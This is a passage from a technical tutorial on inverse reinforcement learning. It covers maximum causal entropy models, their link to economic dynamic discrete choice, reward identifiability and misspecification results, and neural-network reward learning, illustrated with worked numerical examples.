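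The path model can match the same disaster rate only with θ = −0.51, which understates how much the demonstrator dislikes disaster. It then predicts the shortcut on 44% of trips. The model does even worse for a demonstrator who never takes the shortcut, because the path that reaches the goal by luck keeps its weight however far θ falls, so the model still predicts the shortcut a third of the time.

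Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They made five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. They learned one reward from these with maximum margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy, then scored the optimal controller for each under the true reward. The margin method's controller did poorly because no reward makes such noisy flying optimal. The causal-entropy controller flew better than the demonstrations. The task favored this result, since the true reward was quadratic in the helicopter's state and actions, and Ziebart and colleagues show that for such rewards the learned controller always does at least as well as the demonstrator.

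### Agreement with maximum likelihood

The same weights come from maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so only the actions matter, and the log probability of each action is its soft advantage. Along a trajectory, Gleave and Toyer sum

Σₜ γᵗ ( Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ).

Replacing Q with its definition gives r(sₜ, aₜ) plus the discounted average value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. On average, each state's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the rewards and the value of the starting state s₀:

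L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − V(s₀),

apart from a constant. E_D is the average over the demonstrations. The gradient of V(s₀) is the policy's expected total of the gradient of r, so for a linear reward ∇L(θ) = μ_D − μ(π), exactly the step in the algorithm. (If γ is below 1, L is not quite a log-likelihood, because it gives less weight to later actions.)

The cancellation assumes that next states in the demonstrations occur as often as the transition probabilities imply, which may not hold in a small sample. Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut on four of ten trips and meets disaster on three of those four. The likelihood of the actions depends only on how often the demonstrator took the shortcut, and maximizing it gives θ = −0.81. Matching the raw disaster rate of 30% would require a policy that takes the shortcut 60% of the time, so θ would be +0.81, implying that the demonstrator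 prefers disaster. One way to avoid this error is to compute the demonstrator's feature expectations from the observed actions and the known transition probabilities, which here means counting each shortcut as half a disaster. Ziebart and colleagues note that this also guarantees that some policy can satisfy the constraints.

The two derivations part ways when the reward is not linear. In the entropy derivation, the reward arises from the constraints: there is one multiplier per feature, so the only reward that can come out is a weighted sum of features. A neural network has no fixed list of features whose averages the policy could match. But the likelihood is still well defined, and its gradient is

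∇L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ∇r replaces the features, though it changes with θ. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The likelihood may also now have separate local peaks.

### The deterministic case

When each action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average over. With γ = 1, the soft Bellman equations then become

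exp(V(s)) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) exp(V(s′)),

which is the path model's backward pass with Z(s) = exp(V(s)). The policy exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) then equals the path model's driving policy. The causal model and the path model are therefore identical on a road map, and the Pittsburgh results apply to both.

Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the causal model still handles overlapping routes poorly, giving a third each to three equally good paths even when two of them are nearly the same road. They let the weight on entropy vary from state to state and learn it along with the reward. With a weight near zero at the junction where the two similar roads split, the choice between them adds almost nothing to the junction's value, so the distinct path gets a probability of 50% and the similar ones get 25% each. They report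 that this recovers both rewards and trajectories better than the standard model on taxi data and on a grid world.

### Two reasons for the entropy term

One justification for maximizing causal entropy is that the observer knows only the demonstrator's feature expectations and should assume nothing else about the policy. As with the path model, this can also be stated in terms of log loss. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any predictor that forecasts each action from what has happened so far. The worst case is over all policies with the demonstrator's feature expectations.

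Mai and colleagues prove a more general version by treating prediction as a game. An opponent picks the demonstrator's policy, subject to the constraints, to make the loss large, and the predictor picks a forecast to make it small. If the opponent moves first, the best forecast is the policy the opponent picked, and the loss is that policy's causal entropy, so the opponent picks the policy with the highest causal entropy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the outcome is the same if the predictor moves first. Ziebart and colleagues add that this guarantee does not hold for maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states.

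The guarantee concerns how well the model predicts actions, and it assumes exact feature expectations and a known environment. θ can predict a person's actions well without being that person's actual reward.

The other justification is a theory of the demonstrator, who prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. Gleave and Toyer value this because it gives every possible demonstration some probability, so a few mistakes can't rule out a sensible reward. A rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions:

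π(a | s) = exp(λ(Q(s, a) − V(s))), with V(s) = (1/λ) log Σₐ exp(λQ(s, a)).

This policy maximises expected return plus 1/λ times the causal entropy. If one of two actions is better by one unit, the demonstrator picks it 52.5% of the time at λ = 0.1, 73% at λ = 1 and 99.3% at λ = 5. The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches perfect as λ grows. Multiplying every reward by λ and setting λ to 1 gives the same policy, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Most papers therefore fix λ at 1.

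The two justifications lead to the same formula but have to be defended differently. Least commitment is a rule for the observer and involves no claim about how the demonstrator decides, whereas noisy choice is a hypothesis about the demonstrator that can be wrong. It implies that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the reward lost increases. Suppose a driver misreads the map and takes the risky shortcut once in a hundred trips. To fit this, λ must be about 0.09, but a driver with that λ would choose a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 only 52% of the time. Real people can easily be good at small choices and still occasionally make a terrible mistake.

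### The same model in economics

Economists had been using nearly the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, for two decades. In this model, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as keeping or replacing a car, and the analyst infers the person's preferences from those choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the model to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and John Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices.

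In these models people do not make mistakes. At each step the person sees the state s and also a private shock ε(a) for each action, perhaps a mood or an errand, which the analyst can't see. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale σ, the analyst sees action a with probability

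exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), summed over the available actions a′.

The expected value of the best option is σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1/λ, this is the soft value, the choice probabilities are the soft policy, and Q satisfies the same soft Bellman equation.

The entropy term, which acts in IRL as a bonus for randomising, corresponds in the economic model to the part of the reward that the analyst doesn't observe. A person picks an unlikely action only when its shock is unusually large, and the average shock of a chosen action is −σ log π(a | s), or 4.6σ for an action with a 1% probability. The average over chosen actions is σ times the entropy of the choice.

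Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic", but they see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. The interpretation matters even though the probabilities are the same. For example, adding a second, identical road raises the soft value of a junction by log 2 when λ is 1. The extra road makes drivers better off if they have private reasons that differ between the two roads, but not if the randomness is only error.

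The estimation methods are similar as well. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood and solves the soft Bellman equation for each candidate, as the IRL algorithm does. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this repeated planning by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. When the reward is linear in K features, the analyst then solves only K + 1 systems of linear equations, once, before searching for the weights. However, errors in the estimated probabilities make the final weights less precise.

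### A defence of the path model

Snoswell and colleagues suggest that researchers may not yet have made full use of the 2008 model, and they derive its formula for random environments, which had rested on a heuristic argument. Let q(τ) be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along a path τ, leaving out the agent's choices. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) to find the path distribution p closest to these dynamics among those that match the demonstrator's features. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(τ) = log q(τ) + θ·φ(τ) + constant, or p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the 2008 formula. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, q is 1 for every possible path, so the problem reduces to maximising entropy.

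But this does not answer the objection about luck. The minimisation is over all distributions on paths, including those that no policy can produce, so it can still change the odds of a coin toss if it accepts a penalty in the objective. The risky shortcut therefore still has a probability of one third.

Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the algorithm in the 2008 paper and its 2010 revision do not compute the model's expected visits exactly. The proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. There, the published forward pass gives each state the same number of visits whatever the reward, whereas the formula gives higher probability to paths through rewarding states.

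The example also shows the formula's weakness. If two such states have rewards 0 and 1, the exact path model puts the agent in the better state 73% of the time, but no agent in that environment could be there more than half the time on average. The published algorithm does not compute the path model correctly, but in this case its result is correct for the environment.

The exact algorithm keeps the path model's two sweeps and includes the transition probabilities in both. If demonstrations differed in length, the running time would grow with the square of the longest demonstration's length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by padding the shorter demonstrations with an extra state that carries no reward. This made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a small grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

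They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. For each learned reward, they found the optimal policy and measured how much value it lost under the true reward, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the revised one. The exact algorithm's rewards also made the demonstrations far more probable, with a log-likelihood of −133 against −336 and −365. These results are good evidence that the approximation can do serious harm. The comparison did not include causal entropy, so the results are not evidence against it. The Porto taxi test can't settle whether causal entropy performs worse either, because its transitions are deterministic.

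In FrozenLake, even an optimal agent slips into a hole on about 18% of attempts. With these failures in the data, the exact algorithm's error never fell to zero, however many demonstrations it had. The error did fall to zero when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful attempts. One would expect this from a model that treats outcomes as choices, because under such a model a fall counts as evidence that the demonstrator did not much mind falling.

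## Which rewards the demonstrations leave open

Many different rewards fit the demonstrations even if the demonstrator chooses actions as the causal model assumes and the observer has watched long enough to know every action probability exactly.

Maximum entropy selects one policy for the observer to fit from all those with the commuter's average mileage. Gleave and Toyer describe the principle as breaking ties between reward functions, but it does so only when the rewards lead to different soft policies. If two rewards lead to the same soft policy, its causal entropy is the same under both, so entropy cannot be used to choose between them.

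A short list of features can hide this problem. In the motorway example, only one value of θ fits the data because the observer decided in advance that only the motorway matters.

### Potential shaping in a three-state corridor

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. It does not change the soft policy either:

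1. Averaged over next states, the shaped reward is r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).
2. Try Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) as the new soft state value. The new action value is then r̃(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)(V(s′) − Φ(s′)). The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, which leaves Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
3. The logarithm of Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) is V(s) − Φ(s), so the guess satisfies the soft Bellman equations. With γ below 1 they have only one solution.
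4. The soft advantage Q̃(s, a) − Ṽ(s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Since this is the log probability of the action, the policy is the same as before.

For example, suppose a corridor has states 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. Each attempt to go right earns 1, each attempt to go left earns 0, and γ is 0.9. All three states have the soft value log(1 + e)/0.1 = 13.13, and the agent tries to go right 73% of the time. Suppose we then shape the reward with potentials of 0, −10 and −20 for the three states.

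| State and move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 1 | −8 | 12.82 | 12.82 | 73% |
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | 11.82 | 11.82 | 27% |
| 2, right | 1 | −7 | 12.82 | 22.82 | 73% |
| 2, left | 0 | 10 | 11.82 | 21.82 | 27% |
| 3, right | 1 | 3 | 12.82 | 32.82 | 73% |
| 3, left | 0 | 11 | 11.82 | 31.82 | 27% |

In every state, the shaped reward is 8 to 17 units higher for going left than for going right. The agent still goes right 73% of the time, because it can then get larger rewards in the states further right. Someone who read only the shaped rewards could easily conclude that this agent dislikes going right.

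### Scale

Doubling every reward doesn't change a perfect optimiser's policy, but it makes a soft agent more consistent. In the corridor, the soft agent would go right 88% of the time instead of 73%. If λ is fixed, we can therefore infer the scale of the reward from the soft agent's policy.

Skalse and Abate prove that the policy depends on the reward's scale in every sensible model of noisy choice. Suppose a model's policy changes continuously with the reward but ignores its scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero then leaves the policy unchanged, so by continuity it must equal the policy for a reward of zero. The model would therefore predict the same behaviour for every reward. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect optimiser, because its policy can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly.

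### Any state values will do

Shaping gives some of the rewards that fit a soft policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the soft policy and v the soft state value. With λ = 1 it is

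r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

We can check this by adding the discounted average of v(s′) to the reward, which gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities sum to one, log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) = v(s), as required.

Two rewards in this family differ by exactly a shaping term, whose potential is the difference in their state values. So shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in rewards that depend only on the state and action. Cao and colleagues also explain the size of this ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action probabilities to determine them, which leaves n numbers free. The corridor has six rewards and three independent probabilities, which leaves three numbers free.

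Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = log π(a | s), or −0.31 for right and −1.31 for left. An agent with this reward gains nothing by planning ahead, since every state has the same value. The reward fits perfectly but only copies the policy, so it has no advantage over behavioural cloning.

A reward that may also depend on the next state is ambiguous in a second way. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action doesn't change behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. For example, giving the risky shortcut −200 when it reaches the goal and +101 when it ends in disaster produces the same behaviour as the original 1 and −100, because the averages are equal. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and this redistribution are the only changes to the reward that preserve a soft policy.

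Neither change affects how policies rank if the environment stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. A soft demonstrator reveals how every policy ranks, including ones it would rarely follow, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. A perfect demonstrator makes no mistakes, so it reveals only which policies are best, except in trivial environments.

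The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. If the shortcut now leads to disaster 90% of the time, its expected value under the redistributed reward is 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.9, and an agent trained on that reward would take the shortcut. Shaped rewards can fail in a similar way, and later work on adversarial training tries to prevent this.

### When the reward is fixed up to a constant

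Adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy in a continuing task, so an observer can at best recover the reward up to a constant. One way to do this is to watch two demonstrators who have the same reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently.

Cao and colleagues write the formula above once for each demonstrator and set the two expressions equal. This gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown state values. The equations fix the reward up to a constant if the two decision problems are what they call value-distinguishing. Let E₁ and E₂ be the averages over next states in the two environments. The condition is that

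w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for all s and a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the same reward into the same shaped reward.

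The corridor meets the condition when agents have two different discount factors. Suppose a second agent also earns 1 for going right and 0 for going left, but has γ = 0.5. It too goes right 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward in the table, which fitted the first agent perfectly, the second would go right less than 5% of the time in every state, so its behaviour rules that reward out.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two demonstrators to be enough to identify the reward. It also gives versions for three environments and for a change of discount factor alone. Even when such a condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues warn that this can happen if the two environments are too similar, because the equations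 are then nearly degenerate.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested a fine grid of discount-factor pairs for two demonstrators in a toy environment. For every pair, exactly one reward (up to a constant) reproduced both policies, but it was not necessarily the true reward. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

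A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a known end. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps. The path model's exponential formula applies there, so behaviour determines the returns of all trajectories from a given start, up to a shared constant. Each return must then be split into rewards for single steps. If the agent can reach every state from every other, this is possible for long enough tasks exactly when the lengths of the environment's loops have no common divisor above 1.

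An environment with two rooms fails this test if the agent must switch rooms at every step, because every loop then has an even length. Adding c to all rewards in one room and subtracting c/γ from all rewards in the other doesn't change the agent's behavior. Letting the agent stay where it is adds a loop of length 1, so the environment passes. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

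The corridor also passes the test because of its end walls. Shaping relies on a later state value to cancel the potential, but no later value exists after the last step. In state 1, the original reward predicts that the agent goes right on the last step 73% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 0.03%. This difference helps distinguish the two rewards only if the demonstrator knows when the task ends and plans accordingly, which a commuter or a mouse may not do.

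Randomness in the environment can also make it impossible to identify the reward. Kim and colleagues use an environment where actions do not affect the next state, as Snoswell and colleagues do in their proof. The agent cannot move towards a better state, so its behaviour does not reveal which state is better. Cao and colleagues extend the finite-horizon result to random environments, but they require the agent's actions to vary enough in how they affect the time it spends in each state.

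### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of these results assume that the demonstrator follows the causal model exactly. Skalse and Abate work out how far a demonstrator can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward ranks policies wrongly. If the demonstrator is assumed to behave perfectly, any departure can make the ranking wrong. With the causal model, the ranking stays correct only if the error is in the value of λ. The same is true of the action-based model, which compares actions by the return from behaving optimally afterwards. But the reward inferred with the action-based model still identifies the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

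The causal model lacks that last protection because the action it predicts most often may not be the best one. Suppose one road leads to a destination worth 0.5, and another leads to a junction with two destinations worth 0 each. The first road is better, but the junction has a soft value of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts the second road 55% of the time.

The two models can even infer motorway weights with opposite signs from the same data. If drivers follow the action-based model and take the motorway on 40% of trips, their true weight is −0.41, a mild dislike, but the causal model infers +0.29. Under the causal model, two-thirds of drivers with no preference would take one of the two local routes, so a 40% share for the motorway implies a liking for it.

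Errors about the environment are harder to bound. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible. They proved that no bound below 0.5 holds on the error in the reward, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

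To see why, suppose that in the corridor the demonstrator's γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Every reward made by shaping the original with γ = 0.89 then fits, including one with potentials of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 in states 1, 2 and 3. At the true discount factor, the shaping does not quite cancel and leaves a penalty of 10 for entering state 2 and 20 for entering state 3, so the best policy is to go left. The theorem covers the worst reward that fits. A typical error may be much smaller, because an observer who preferred small or simple rewards would not pick potentials in the thousands.

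Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed policy can mislead badly, but the same caution applies. An agent that earns 0.001 for going right goes right 50.025% of the time, and one that earns 0.001 for going left goes right 49.975% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but no realistic number of observations would be enough to distinguish them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards this close to zero, which seem unlikely in practice.

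Real departures from the model can be large. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and give losses more weight than gains. The standard models include neither tendency. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

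### Goals and irrationality

If people are not softly rational, the observer could try to learn how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The pair explains the person's behaviour if p(R) is the observed policy.

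Any reward function can reproduce the demonstrations if it is paired with a suitable planner. A commuter who usually takes the motorway may like motorways and plan well, or may hate them and plan badly enough to usually choose one anyway. Formally, reward −r with rationality −λ gives exactly the same action probabilities as reward r with rationality λ. Observing the commuter in more cities does not help, because both explanations predict the same choices there too.

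The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour yields the policy by a very short computation, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
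3. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols. So the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes. Choosing the simplest account would then give the wrong answer. They call these results semi-formal. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one can invent a language that describes the true planner and reward in a single symbol, although nobody could choose that language without already knowing the answer.

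The earlier identification results still hold despite this argument, because Cao and colleagues fix the planner in advance. Once the observer assumes soft choice with a known, positive λ, the reversed pair is ruled out and only the ambiguity from shaping remains. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which the observed behaviour cannot confirm, because any policy that gives every action some probability is softly rational for some reward.

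### Assumptions, other evidence and sets of rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observers need assumptions and ask where those assumptions should come from. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests they share assumptions about goals and planning that could be given to a machine. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as steep short-term discounting or risk aversion. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step but ran into serious practical difficulties.

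Another option is to ask a person which of two trajectories is better, including trajectories that no demonstrator would produce. Gleave and Toyer note that this can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but requires more mental effort from the person. The answers are still behaviour, so the algorithm has to assume something about how they relate to what the person wants, although a direct answer is perhaps easier to interpret than a demonstration such as a drive across a city.

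An observer can also consider many possible rewards instead of picking one. Bayesian IRL computes a probability for every reward, given the demonstrations and a prior, but Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had shown it to work only in fairly simple environments. A feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies stated constraints and requires no model of how the demonstrator's mistakes arise.

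*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several demonstrators of unequal skill, each acting alone. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on how far their expected return falls short of the optimum. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. To fix the scale of ε, it considers only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs, and scales each occupancy measure to sum to one.

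Each new demonstrator only adds constraints, so the set of rewards left open can shrink but never grow. It is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ε is less than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. This condition is demanding. If 100 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 20% of their time on other pairs, ε must be below 0.002.

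Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how well an optimal policy performs under the rewards that remain. The first is strong when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has small limits. The second needs no good demonstrator, but it does require that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is near their limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. Demonstrations from a poor driver can therefore help rule out wrong rewards if the observer knows how poor the driver is.

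One baseline is maximum-entropy IRL with a separate λ for each demonstrator, fixed in advance from the declared skill levels. Data can be constructed that make the first guarantee arbitrarily tight, while the optimal policy's value under the baseline's reward remains at least a constant below the highest achievable. This happens because maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a common mistake.

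For example, suppose one skilled commuter always takes route A and has a limit of 0.01, while twenty novices take route C on four days out of five and have limits of 0.8. If the observer sets λ to 5 for the skilled commuter and 1 for the novices, and watches everyone for the same number of days, the maximum-likelihood reward for route C is 0.35 higher than for route A. In the feasible set, it can be at most 0.01 higher, because otherwise the skilled commuter would exceed their limit.

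This result concerns constructed data and values of λ that the observer fixes beforehand, so it does not show that every maximum-entropy method fails with mixed demonstrators. The feasible-set method also depends heavily on the declared limits. If someone overstates the skilled commuter's ability, the method may discard the true reward. The set also contains a constant reward, however many demonstrators the observer adds, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need a further rule to choose a useful reward from the set.

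## Neural-network rewards, by planning and by sampling

Most of the rewards fitted so far are weighted sums of features, θ·φ, which cannot represent some simple preferences. Objectworld, a standard IRL benchmark, is a grid containing coloured objects, and only two of the colours, say red and blue, affect the reward. A cell's reward is +1 if it is near both a red and a blue object, −1 if it is near a red object but not a blue one, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 for cells near a red object and 0 elsewhere, and let b be the same for blue. In a weighted sum of a and b, being near a blue object must add the same amount everywhere. In Objectworld it adds 2 near a red object and nothing elsewhere, so no choice of weights can reproduce the reward.

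A neural network can represent this reward as 2h − a, using a single hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 only when a cell is near both colours. The observer replaces θ·φ(s, a) with r_θ(s, a), the output of a network that takes the features as input and has θ as its weights. In practice, training finds the useful combinations of features, so nobody specifies the hidden units by hand.

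### Sending the visit error through the network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the algorithm for linear rewards needs only one change. The likelihood depends on θ only through the table of rewards r(s, a). If every entry of that table were free, each would be the weight of a feature that counts visits to one state-action pair. The rule of observed minus expected features then gives

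∂L/∂r(s, a) = ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a),

where ρ_D and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and of the soft policy for the current reward. By the chain rule,

∇L(θ) = Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Planning gives the difference in visits, and backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, gives ∇r_θ by working backwards from the output to find how much each weight affects it. For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is just φ, so the update reduces to the earlier rule.

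To see what the network adds, suppose an observer fits a linear reward to Objectworld until the features match, then compares visits per trip.

| Cell | True reward | Observed minus expected visits | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| Near red only | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Near blue only | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Near neither | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The errors cancel over the cells near red and over the cells near blue, so the linear model has a gradient of zero and stops learning, although it is wrong about every kind of cell. In a network that contains h, the weight on h has a gradient of +2, so training continues.

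In each round, Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm runs the network on every state to get a map of rewards, then computes the expected visits to each state as the linear algorithm does. It passes the differences between demonstrated and expected visits back through the network to adjust the weights, with a small penalty on large weights.

### What the network gives up

The likelihood is still concave in the table of rewards, but not in the weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the reward unchanged, so for any best set of weights there is another that is equally good. The weights halfway between the two usually give a different reward with a lower likelihood, which could not happen if the likelihood were concave. Training from different starting points can therefore end at different rewards.

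Neural-network rewards also lack the feature-matching guarantee. Training stops when the visit errors, weighted by ∇r_θ, sum to zero. At that point, the network's derivatives have the same average under the demonstrator and the learned policy. Those derivatives may be unrelated to what the demonstrator values, so Abbeel and Ng's argument about equal returns no longer applies.

That argument would hold again if the network were flexible enough to remove every visit error, since equal visits imply equal returns under any reward. But training could then produce any reward in the family that Cao and colleagues describe, including log π(a | s), which only copies the policy. Using a short list of features instead would exclude most of that family.

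### Grid worlds and a golf cart

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a small network with two hidden layers on 32-by-32 Objectworld maps. Their demonstrator followed the optimal policy but chose 30% of its actions at random, so its mistakes were not distributed as the maximum-entropy model assumes. They scored each method by finding the optimal policy for its learned reward and measuring how much value that policy lost under the true reward, on both the training map and new random maps.

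The linear model did poorly, as expected. The network matched Gaussian-process IRL but needed more demonstrations. Gaussian-process IRL is an earlier nonlinear method that estimates a state's reward from its similarity to a set of reference states. The network also overfitted slightly more than Gaussian-process IRL when the map contained extra colours that had no effect on the reward.

The network outperformed the Gaussian process on a second benchmark, Binaryworld, where every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its three-by-three neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Two neighbourhoods that differ in one cell can thus have opposite rewards, which is a problem for the Gaussian process because it predicts similar rewards for similar neighbourhoods. Its reward map was too smooth, and it needed many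 more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible neighbourhoods. The network learned the counting rule with high accuracy.

These benchmarks still supply features such as the distance to the nearest red object. In a further test, the network received only the raw map and had to learn spatial relations with convolutional filters, which apply the same function to each small patch. With enough extra demonstrations, it performed nearly as well as it had with the ready-made features. It could not have done better, because the true reward was a function of exactly those features.

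Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, applied the method to a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes in England. Over a year, 13 people drove the cart for more than 120 km, which yielded over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. Laser scanners mapped the surroundings onto a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the network received each cell's mean height, its variance in height and whether any scan had reached it.

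The learned reward map clearly outperformed the hand-designed one the group was using on its vehicles. It also kept working when the researchers added errors to the sensors' calibration, which made the hand-designed map fail catastrophically. The network had learned from data with the same errors, so it could associate a displaced obstacle with the place where people steered. This protects against a constant error, but presumably not against a sensor that shifts after training.

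### Choosing a form for the reward

Later work suggests that a well-chosen formula can beat a general-purpose network when demonstrations are scarce. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward fall with the distance between a state's features and a learned point θ:

r(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)².

With ordinary distance, this expands to θ·φ minus half the squared lengths of φ and θ, so each feature still contributes separately. Rusu and colleagues instead measure distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the volume around a point grows exponentially with the radius. There

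d(φ, θ) = arcosh( √(1 + ‖φ‖²) √(1 + ‖θ‖²) − φ·θ ).

The effect of one feature now depends on the others. If θ is at the origin, moving one unit away along one feature lowers the reward by 0.39. Moving one unit along each of two features lowers it by 0.66, less than the 0.78 it would be if the effects added. With ordinary distance, the two reductions would be 0.5 and 1.

On Objectworld maps with 50 objects, the hyperbolic reward lost less value than a network reward, including on maps with the objects in new places. Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using the visitor's position and distances to 13 exhibits as features. The hyperbolic reward, with 15 parameters, predicted paths better than a network with 1,601. This is weaker evidence than the Objectworld result because there were only 18 paths for training, few enough for a network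 of that size to overfit, and four for testing.

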